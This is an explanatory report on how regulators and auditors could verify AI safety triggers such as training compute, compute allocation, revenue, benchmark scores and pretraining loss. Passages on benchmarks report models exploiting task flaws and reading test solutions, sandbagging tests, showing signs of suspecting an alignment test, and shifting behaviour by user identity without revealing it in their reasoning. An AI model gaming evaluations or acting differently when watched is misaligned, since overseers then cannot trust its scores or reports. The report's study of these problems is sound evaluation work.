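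A signed reply about a chip's location doesn't show what the chip has been computing. To show that, the chip or a device attached to it would have to record its workloads in a form the owner couldn't alter. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported in August that a small group of engineers was still working on technology to verify a slowdown inside data centres. A regulator would therefore have to use bills, inventories and logs in 2026 and probably for some time after.

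### What the public can estimate

People without access to any of these records have to infer the compute. They may know roughly how many chips a company has, or guess a model's size from its speed and price. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, describes the results as poor. Epoch AI's estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and about half of the models in its data, mostly leading ones, have no estimate. Almost every leading model of the past year lacked even a crude figure, and no developer had published its own.

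The European Commission accepts an error of 30 *per cent*. If an estimate of 10^26 operations could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. That range includes every legal threshold.

Ritchie argues that the companies could publish their figures within a day, because they already need them for reports to regulators. Publishing them would help researchers who want to know how much of AI progress comes from bigger training runs. The figures would be less useful as evidence that a model is below a threshold, because only a regulator with the logs could check them.

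### When leading models are close to the threshold

On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). But four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

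backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, added that many of the models had used considerably less than 10^26, and that Anthropic had confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

Vladimir Nesov, one of the outside estimators, explained in the same thread how an earlier guess could have been too high. Nesov had supposed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, for which the formula gives 3 × 10^26 operations. The revised guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Nesov had estimated the models' size partly from Anthropic's profit on serving them, and had assumed that its chips ran at 60% to 70% of capacity. A figure of about 40% now seemed more likely. Nesov also suspected that Anthropic had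 trained the models with 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers.

Each of the earlier assumptions was reasonable, and Anthropic has not confirmed either those or the new ones. Together, the changes in assumptions lowered the estimate from three times California's threshold to somewhat below it.

Kaplan's statement means that, on Anthropic's own count, most of its 2026 models fall below any legal threshold of 10^26 operations. California's duty to publish a report on each new model therefore does not apply to them. The law's heavier duties apply to the company, and one model above the threshold is enough to trigger them. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, which is consistent with Kaplan's "most". But if none of its models had, the law would not require Anthropic to publish a safety framework, however large its revenue.

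The statement also makes the checks more demanding. If leading models used 10^27 operations, a regulator's estimate could be off by a factor of five and still correctly place them above California's threshold of 10^26. For models near the threshold, the outcome depends on utilisation and on what is counted. Nesov speculates that one Opus model may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If a model took 8 × 10^25 operations and its teacher took 3 × 10^26, counting the model alone would put it below the threshold, while counting both, under the principles of Casper and colleagues, would put it at almost four times the threshold.

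Legislators could lower the threshold, but inspectors would then have to find smaller training runs. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100 chips need about five months to perform 10^26 operations, and 2,000 could perform 10^25 in the same time. backslashN worries that this undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large chip clusters, because a secret project could do dangerous work with unmonitored compute. Nesov is less pessimistic, arguing that the risk depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and the newest methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it.

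That answer holds only until the methods improve again. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already recommended that regulators update such thresholds over time and use them as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Kaplan's disclosure is compatible with this recommendation, but a filter that needs frequent updating also needs reliable figures for recent models, which the public does not have.

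### Auditing how a company divides its compute

Nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model if a safety measure is triggered by the share of a company's compute that goes into making its models more capable. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to slow down AI development, proposed that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors verify the disclosures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the auditors would have to confirm both that the chips they can see do what the company claims and that the company has no chips they can't see. Nuclear inspectors face the same problems of correctness and completeness.

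*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure in which the company keeps a database of every piece of work its chips do. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the type of chip, who started the work and, where a model was answering questions, whether the answers were later used in training. The last field is there to distinguish reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation from serving customers, which they otherwise resemble.

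The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. Next it sorts the work, partly with AI and partly by hand, into research that improves capabilities and everything else. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. Finally, it estimates how much of the time its chips were idle.

In one example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Another 2% goes on serving customers in ways that feed back into training. Other research and filters against misuse take 4% each, and 7% is idle. The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, with an estimate of its error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as not improving capabilities. It would choose those projects at random, giving larger ones a greater chance, so that a large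 mislabelled project would probably be included.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. The remaining error would come from computing power missing from the logs, work assigned to the wrong category, and the conversion between types of chip. The 6% figure is their projection, not the result of a trial audit. The category of capabilities research also has no clear boundary, as they admit, so two honest auditors might classify the same projects differently.

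An error of 6% would be small enough for some purposes. Dean and Larsen give the example of a slowdown in which capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. If the true share were 26%, the company would be breaking its promise, but an auditor could still see that most of the reduction had happened. The same error is far too large for a threshold that applies to a single model, because 6% of a big company's yearly capacity can exceed the amount that triggers California's law.

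Parts of this are already happening. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its compute and announced that it would bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures from inside the company. Dean and Larsen would like companies to include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires, so that a false one could bring a penalty, and later in their financial reports, where the liability is greater. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a new law that sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Auditors of compute would need engineering knowledge and access to the scheduling logs, which ordinary accountants don't have.

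### Revenue and research spending

Accountants have a long-established way of checking a company's revenue. They compare invoices, contracts and bank records, and sign an opinion for which they can be sued. A regulator that wants to know whether a developer took in more than $500 million last year can ask for its audited accounts. Anyone can read the accounts of a publicly traded company. Private companies usually keep theirs confidential, so the public may have to rely on press reports, but this hardly matters for the largest developers because their revenue is so far above $500 million.

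The law still has to define whose revenue counts. California includes the revenue of the developer's affiliates, so a company can't avoid the threshold by putting its models in a small subsidiary. The amount was a political choice. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents' concerns, and dropped a requirement for independent audits at the same time. An auditor can confirm whether a company's revenue is above the threshold without judging whether the threshold is set at the right level. For example, a well-funded laboratory that trains a very large model but sells nothing stays below it.

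Research spending is closer to the activity that worries legislators, but it is somewhat harder to check. Listed American companies report their total spending on research and development, which auditors examine, but they don't normally separate AI from other research. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, includes two criteria that depend on company finances: spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and development, and having more than $500 million of revenue from "AI-enabled products or services". The audited totals would be nearly enough to check both criteria for a company that makes only AI models. But someone would have to decide how much of Google's search revenue is AI-enabled, which no existing audit covers.

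The cost of training one model is even harder to check, because a company's accounts cover all of its work together. A developer that owns its chips paid for them years earlier and uses them for many models. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, vetoed in 2024, avoided this problem by using a notional price. One of its triggers applied to a developer that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, with the compute valued at the average market price of cloud computing when the fine-tuning began. This method treats developers that own chips and those that rent them alike. But the resulting figure doesn't appear in any accounts, because nobody paid that amount, and the bill let the developer make a reasonable assessment of it. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^24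 operations at 40% utilisation. At $3, it buys a third less. An auditor would have to check the chip-hours, as for a compute trigger, and also agree on the price.

Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, with the rule applying to a developer that crosses either. A company can lower its compute by paying people to write training data, which is expensive, or lower its costs by having a model write the data, which uses more compute. It is difficult to lower both at once. Spending records can also fill gaps in compute records. A developer that buys answers from another company's model to use as training data may not know how much compute they took, but it will have a record of what it paid.

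## Benchmark scores

A benchmark score usually measures danger more directly than compute or spending does, and anyone with the model and the tasks can in principle rerun the test. In practice, outsiders mostly rely on developers for scores. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), companies report most scores for leading models themselves, and independent checks follow weeks to months after release, which is too late for any duty that applies before release.

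### What a re-run needs

To reproduce a score, an outsider needs the same model version, questions, tools, prompts, computing budget and grading method.

The version includes the model's settings. Many models can think for longer or shorter before they answer, and developers don't sell every setting. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it temporarily raised the hacking-test score that its announcement gave for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5%. Outsiders could not have reproduced the higher score because it came from a setting that customers could not buy, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

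Scores on the same benchmark can come from different sets of questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested two models in 2025 on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, because of trouble with the computers that host the problems. Depending on the results for the 23 missing problems, each model's score on the full set could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range.

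Prompts used to affect scores a great deal. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which catalogues cases where the same model received different scores, includes a gap of 24.6 points from wording alone. Prompts matter less for recent models on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions.

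For longer tasks, the biggest influence on scores is the *harness* (or scaffold), the software that gives a model its tools, stores what it has done so far and lets it retry after a mistake. Changing the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

Marking and reporting rules can be just as important. *Rollout Cards* lists two published scores for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that differ by 14.9 points although the model files were identical. It also lists two scores for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified that differ by 15.6 points. In this second case, the step-by-step records of both runs are public, so anyone can re-mark them under a single rule without paying to run the model again. Re-marking checks how the runs were scored, but it can't reveal a run that the developer never published.

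OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report most of these details: the tasks, the model and its settings, the harness, the budget, and how they looked for invalid results. OpenAI's own reports don't always include them. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the technical document for Astra doesn't give the number of questions in the company's internal test of how often the model makes things up. Without that number, nobody can work out how much of a change in the score might be luck.

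### A trigger at 50%

Suppose a rule applies to any model that scores above 50% on a test. The developer reports 46%, and an auditor who repeats the test finds 53%. The standard error, a measure of how far a score typically strays by chance, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the score and n the number of questions. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

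| | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the developer's 46% | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Standard error of the auditor's 53% | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Standard error of the 7-point gap | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Gap divided by its standard error | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | about 16% | about 1 in 100,000 |

With 200 questions, the auditor has no grounds for accusing the developer of anything. Neither of them can tell which side of the threshold the model is on, because the usual 95% range runs from 39% to 53% for the developer's score and from 46% to 60% for the auditor's. The result is inconclusive, and they would need more questions to settle it.

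With 2,000 questions, the developer's run puts the model clearly below the threshold, at 44% to 48%, and the auditor's puts it clearly above, at 51% to 55%. Something other than luck explains the gap, but the scores alone don't show what. The auditor may have used a better harness, or the developer may have used a different version. The model has crossed the threshold if the rule refers to the best score it can reach and the auditor's successes are genuine, but not if the rule prescribes the developer's settings. A rule that gives only the name of a test and a percentage doesn't specify which score counts.

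The table treats the runs as independent, which is a simplification. If the developer and the auditor used the same questions, hard questions would lower both scores, and the gap between the scores would usually have a smaller error than the table shows. An auditor who has the answers from the developer's run should therefore compare them with its own, question by question.

### Three kinds of access

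Most outsiders reach a model through its *public interface*, where they send questions and receive answers as any customer would. This lets them measure the product on sale, including its safety filters. In June 2026, those filters seriously hampered testers of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters screened every question for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and either refused the flagged ones or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the effect on results from Vals AI, a testing company. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when the refusals counted as failures.

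Neither measures what Fable 5 itself can do. Vals AI also got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so the public interface was least informative about the subjects that most safety triggers concern. Some substitutions were also easy to miss, because Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch to the weaker model in a separate log, not in the answer.

Evaluators can avoid the problem if the developer gives them a version without safety filters. Testing that version suits a rule about what a model is capable of, since filters can fail and anyone who steals the model can remove them, but it does not suit a rule about what customers can get the product to do. The evaluator also usually has only the developer's word that the unfiltered version is otherwise the same as the model on sale.

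With *access to the weights*, the file of numbers that makes up a model, evaluators can run the model on their own machines. They can keep the version fixed, hide their questions from the developer and train the model further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Anyone can do this when the developer publishes the weights, but it takes a lot of hardware and some care. Many testers rent the hardware from a hosting company. Epoch AI compared hosts and found that some cut answers short, returned empty ones or rejected requests when busy. Epoch counted these errors as wrong answers, so the same published model scored differently depending on the host.

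### Where developers and outsiders have disagreed

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, using generous computing settings. No other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, which created the test, ran the released version of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse reported a ranking that placed o3 third, behind two other OpenAI models.

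Chance can't account for the gap of about 15 points, since the standard error of the difference is under 4 points if OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on a different subset of the problems. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it couldn't tell which explanation was right. The model had probably changed as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, found the released o3 significantly weaker than the version it had tested in December.

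The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 was about which version of the model had been ranked. LMArena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. In April 2025 Meta advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for what it called an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, in an announcement quoted by the newsletter thezvi. Meta released a different version. LMArena's organisers wrote, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the ranked model to please human voters. The released version came 32nd when they ranked it, according to TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta denied having inflated its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

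*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on LMArena before the launch, under a policy that let some companies withhold poor results. Picking the best of many scores raises the result even when the model hasn't improved. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will typically be about two standard errors above their true level, or about 7 points on a 200-question test. A developer that wanted to stay below a trigger could report the lowest score instead, and an auditor who saw only that score couldn't tell that it had been selected.

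The 2026 cases are better documented. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on unfamiliar puzzle games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. Even with its reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness. Both harnesses give sound results, but a trigger set at 80% would have applied only under the second.

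Comparisons between models can also mislead when the scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

OpenAI also changed its announcement after publishing it. Forlini compared archived copies and found that the score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% within hours, then rose to 83%. OpenAI explained that results on most tests vary by a few points with the exact version, harness and run. This tier has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. On the other 41, the three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, so the drop of nearly ten points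 was a difference of four problems.

Accurate scores can also make a model look better than it is if the developer chooses which tests to report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and reproduced the developer's result on GPQA Diamond, but the model did worse on a wider set of tests, some of them secret. According to CAISI, as quoted in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*, V4 matched American models about two months old on DeepSeek's figures, but about eight months old on CAISI's. The developer of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for programming, but CAISI measured it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written.

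These disputes are not typical of simple tests. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight leading models, one from each of eight developers, with its own runs, and found no difference larger than chance could explain. Meta, whose LMArena entry caused the scandal, had reported Llama 4 Maverick's score fairly, at 69.8% against Epoch's 67%. The comparison could easily have missed a bias of two or three points, since Epoch's standard errors were about that large. Still, it suggests that outsiders can check a multiple-choice score quite well, and that problems arise when the harness, the budget or human voters affect the result.

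In nearly all these cases, critics suspected the developer of making its own model look too good, because companies publish scores to attract customers. The disputes show how much a score can change, but a developer near a safety threshold would want a lower score, which it could get easily and without necessarily looking dishonest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public puzzles with ARC Prize's standard harness and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI published this to defend its model, but a company that wanted a low score could have used the standard harness and reported 13.3%.

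### How the computing budget changes the score

Tests of AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps, stop each attempt after a set number of tokens. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the effect of raising this limit. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that success on AISI's cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the limit. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit reached 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. On public programming tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

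The effect is largest on long tasks, which matter most for safety. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Models completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, only when the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

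AISI also estimated each model's *time horizon*, here the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the most capable models on its cyber tasks, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A rule for models with horizons above 8 hours would therefore cover these models only if they were tested at the higher budget. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so tests at a budget that was adequate when a regulator wrote the rule may underestimate each new model's ability by a larger amount. Progress over the past year also appeared faster at the higher budget, with a trend about 60% steeper.

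More compute doesn't always raise scores. On a test of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual compute budget, and AISI suspects that extra compute helps less when a model can't check its own work. But a score still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to work out "minimum informative budgets", large enough to show that a model has stopped solving harder tasks.

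A regulator could instead tie the budget to what an attacker might spend. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs $50 and works 2% of the time, a success costs $2,500 on average. That may be cheap for a criminal who can tell when an attempt has worked, so a model that scores only 2% may still be dangerous.

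Generous budgets also limit who can check scores. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on the run in which Astra scored 62.7%, and that covered only one model on one benchmark at one setting. A regulator can afford that, but few members of the public can.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

For any threshold about what a model can do, a failed benchmark run proves less than a successful one, because a run can fail for many reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The harness may have discarded the model's memory, a filter may have blocked the question, the host may have cut off the answer, or the answer key may be wrong. In each case the score understates the model's ability, and a reader can't tell this from the score alone.

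High scores can mislead as well. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small programming model, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because it read the solutions in the test environment, where the testers had left later changes to each program's code. Models may also have seen the questions during training.

An auditor can examine a model's successes one at a time. METR, an evaluation group, first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then read the records and found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded. Reading the records of failures can expose refusals and broken tools, but it can't show what the model would have done with a harness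 that nobody has built yet.

The weight given to a low score in deciding whether a trigger has been met should therefore depend on how hard the developer tried to get a high one, because a low score after little effort mostly reflects how the test was run. A developer that reports 31% against a threshold of 50% should have to show that it tried several harnesses, that the score had stopped rising as the budget increased, and that refusals did not lower the score.

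### Models that react to the tester

A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The evaluation company Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it know that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of the samples with this threat, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the samples without the threat. The result is reassuring about how GPT-5.5 behaved in this test, but much less so about how it would behave in a test it interpreted differently.

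A model's behaviour may also depend on who is asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the non-profit lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. These were 70 each of well-known people in AI, invented colleagues of theirs, celebrities and ordinary Americans. An email address and a short memory file identified the user, as they might in everyday use.

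On average, the differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. The differences were larger for some individuals. Claude gave substantive help with borderline requests 8.1 points more often to Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic, than to ordinary users, and 13 points less often to the linguist Emily Bender. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 stated lower confidence when the user was Askell, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

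Auditors would have trouble spotting when a model's behaviour shifts with the user's identity. In the main experiment, the user's identity appeared in Claude's visible reasoning in under 1% of trials. It had often appeared in older models' reasoning but hardly ever did in that of the newest GPT and Claude models, although their behaviour still shifted. Auditors also cannot avoid the problem by leaving out a few famous names, because in a full repeat with GLM-5.2 the largest effects came from different people.

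The study doesn't show that benchmark scores change with the tester. Zhong and colleagues asked the models how likely they were to solve hard problems, but didn't measure whether they solved fewer for some testers. The results on borderline requests are closer to what a weapons trigger measures, and suggest that an evaluator with a well-known name or employer might get more or less help than a stranger. Auditors could check this cheaply by running part of each test under ordinary identities and comparing the results.

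That wouldn't help if the model detected the test itself. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, said auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that such samples don't let auditors anticipate new problems. For a trigger, Steinhardt's point matters more than Chiodo's, because the rule is meant to apply before the dangerous use occurs.

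### Secret test sets

Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, so the usual defence is to keep the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a public set of puzzles, a semi-private set and a fully private set. The organisers report leading scores only on the semi-private and fully private sets.

Keeping test questions secret prevents leaks from distorting the score, but the public must then trust whoever keeps the questions. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 is more credible than the two-month one because DeepSeek did not help choose the tests, but nobody outside the agency can repeat the part that used secret questions.

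It matters whether the organization that holds a benchmark is independent of the developers it tests. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the material was only verbal, according to The Decoder. The 50 reserved problems make an independent check possible, but a score of 25% on them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

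Errors can also go uncorrected for longer in questions that few people see. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, which together made up 42% of the test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. That outcome is tolerable for a league table but not for a trigger with a fixed threshold, since errors in the answer key alone could have kept a model below the threshold.

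Test makers can reduce this risk without publishing the questions. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers had members of the public attempt every task and kept only the tasks that at least two people solved. This shows the puzzles are solvable, though this method wouldn't work for research mathematics.

Testers also struggle to keep their questions secret when a model runs on its developer's computers, because they have to send the questions there. When Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, ARC Prize declined to run its hidden tests on the model. A regulator could avoid this problem by running the model on computers it controls, or by having the developer delete the questions under supervision. Otherwise, each check exposes questions to the developer and makes the next check less useful.

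### Combining many tests into one index

A single benchmark soon becomes useless as models approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

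where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

The calculation is easy to check because the code is public and a fit takes a few seconds. The input scores are harder to verify, since some come from Epoch's own consistent runs and others from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. An index should be harder to manipulate than a single benchmark, but perhaps not by much. The original fit used 1,324 scores for 179 models, about seven each, so one misleading score could still shift a model's position.

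Small shifts in a model's score matter because the differences between leading models are small. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year and that the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, so an error of 0.1 equals about two months of progress. The scale is also relative. New benchmarks or models can change every model's score, so a law that used the index would have to specify a frozen version. Because the index combines all abilities into one number, a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task may look ordinary. Claude models, for instance, did better on programming than the index predicted and worse on a test involving images.

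Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. These are less likely to have leaked and can include tasks hard enough to separate the newest models. The company has used the index to judge whether its progress is speeding up, which is directly relevant to its threshold for AI research. It fitted a line to the scores of eight earlier models, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which put it roughly five months ahead of the trend, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above it.

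Outsiders can check that division but not the scores behind it. They can't tell whether Mythos Preview's lead comes from all the benchmarks or from a few internal ones, or whether a different selection would have removed it. An evaluator inside the company could recalculate the index with each benchmark left out in turn and publish how much the lead changed, without revealing any test questions.

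## Pretraining loss

Unlike a capability index, pretraining loss comes from a single calculation on a single body of text, so anyone with both the model and the text can easily recompute it and get almost exactly the same number. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a basis for limits on AI development, but researchers disagree about how well it indicates what a model can do.

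### Calculating the loss

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Engineers call the result the *base model*. To measure its loss, they give it text it hasn't seen before and look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

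L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens),

where N is the number of tokens in the text. *Perplexity* is e^L, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30) / 4 ≈ 1.12 nats per token (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce). Its perplexity is about 3.1, so on average it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions. No model can reach zero loss on real text, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

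Measuring pretraining loss requires no tools, harness or token budget, which cause many of the problems with benchmark scores. Letting the model reason before it answers doesn't lower the loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

### Why two developers' figures don't compare

Each developer has its own *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. A longer token contains more text and is harder to predict, so a tokenizer that produces longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the model is just as good. Dividing by the amount of text removes this effect:

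bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and averages 4 bytes per token, while another has a loss of 2.3 nats per token and averages 5 bytes. The first model's loss is about 0.72 bits per byte and the second's is about 0.66, so the second predicts text better despite its higher loss per token. A rule against going below 2.1 nats per token would stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one.

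This would matter for the two companies that have published figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That lowers Anthropic's loss per token, so its models would look closer to a common limit than they were. Several OpenAI employees replied that the correction is easy. They are right, because it only requires counting tokens and bytes.

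Differences in the text are harder to correct for. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own program code, and one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's. No formula can convert between the two losses, so both models would have to be tested on the same text. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Even the slopes must be compared carefully, because a fall of 0.1 may represent more progress on one text than on another.

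### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly make use of it. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. On this view, better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, so developers should measure it when they set safety standards.

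Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. The proposal doesn't give a value for the first limit. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

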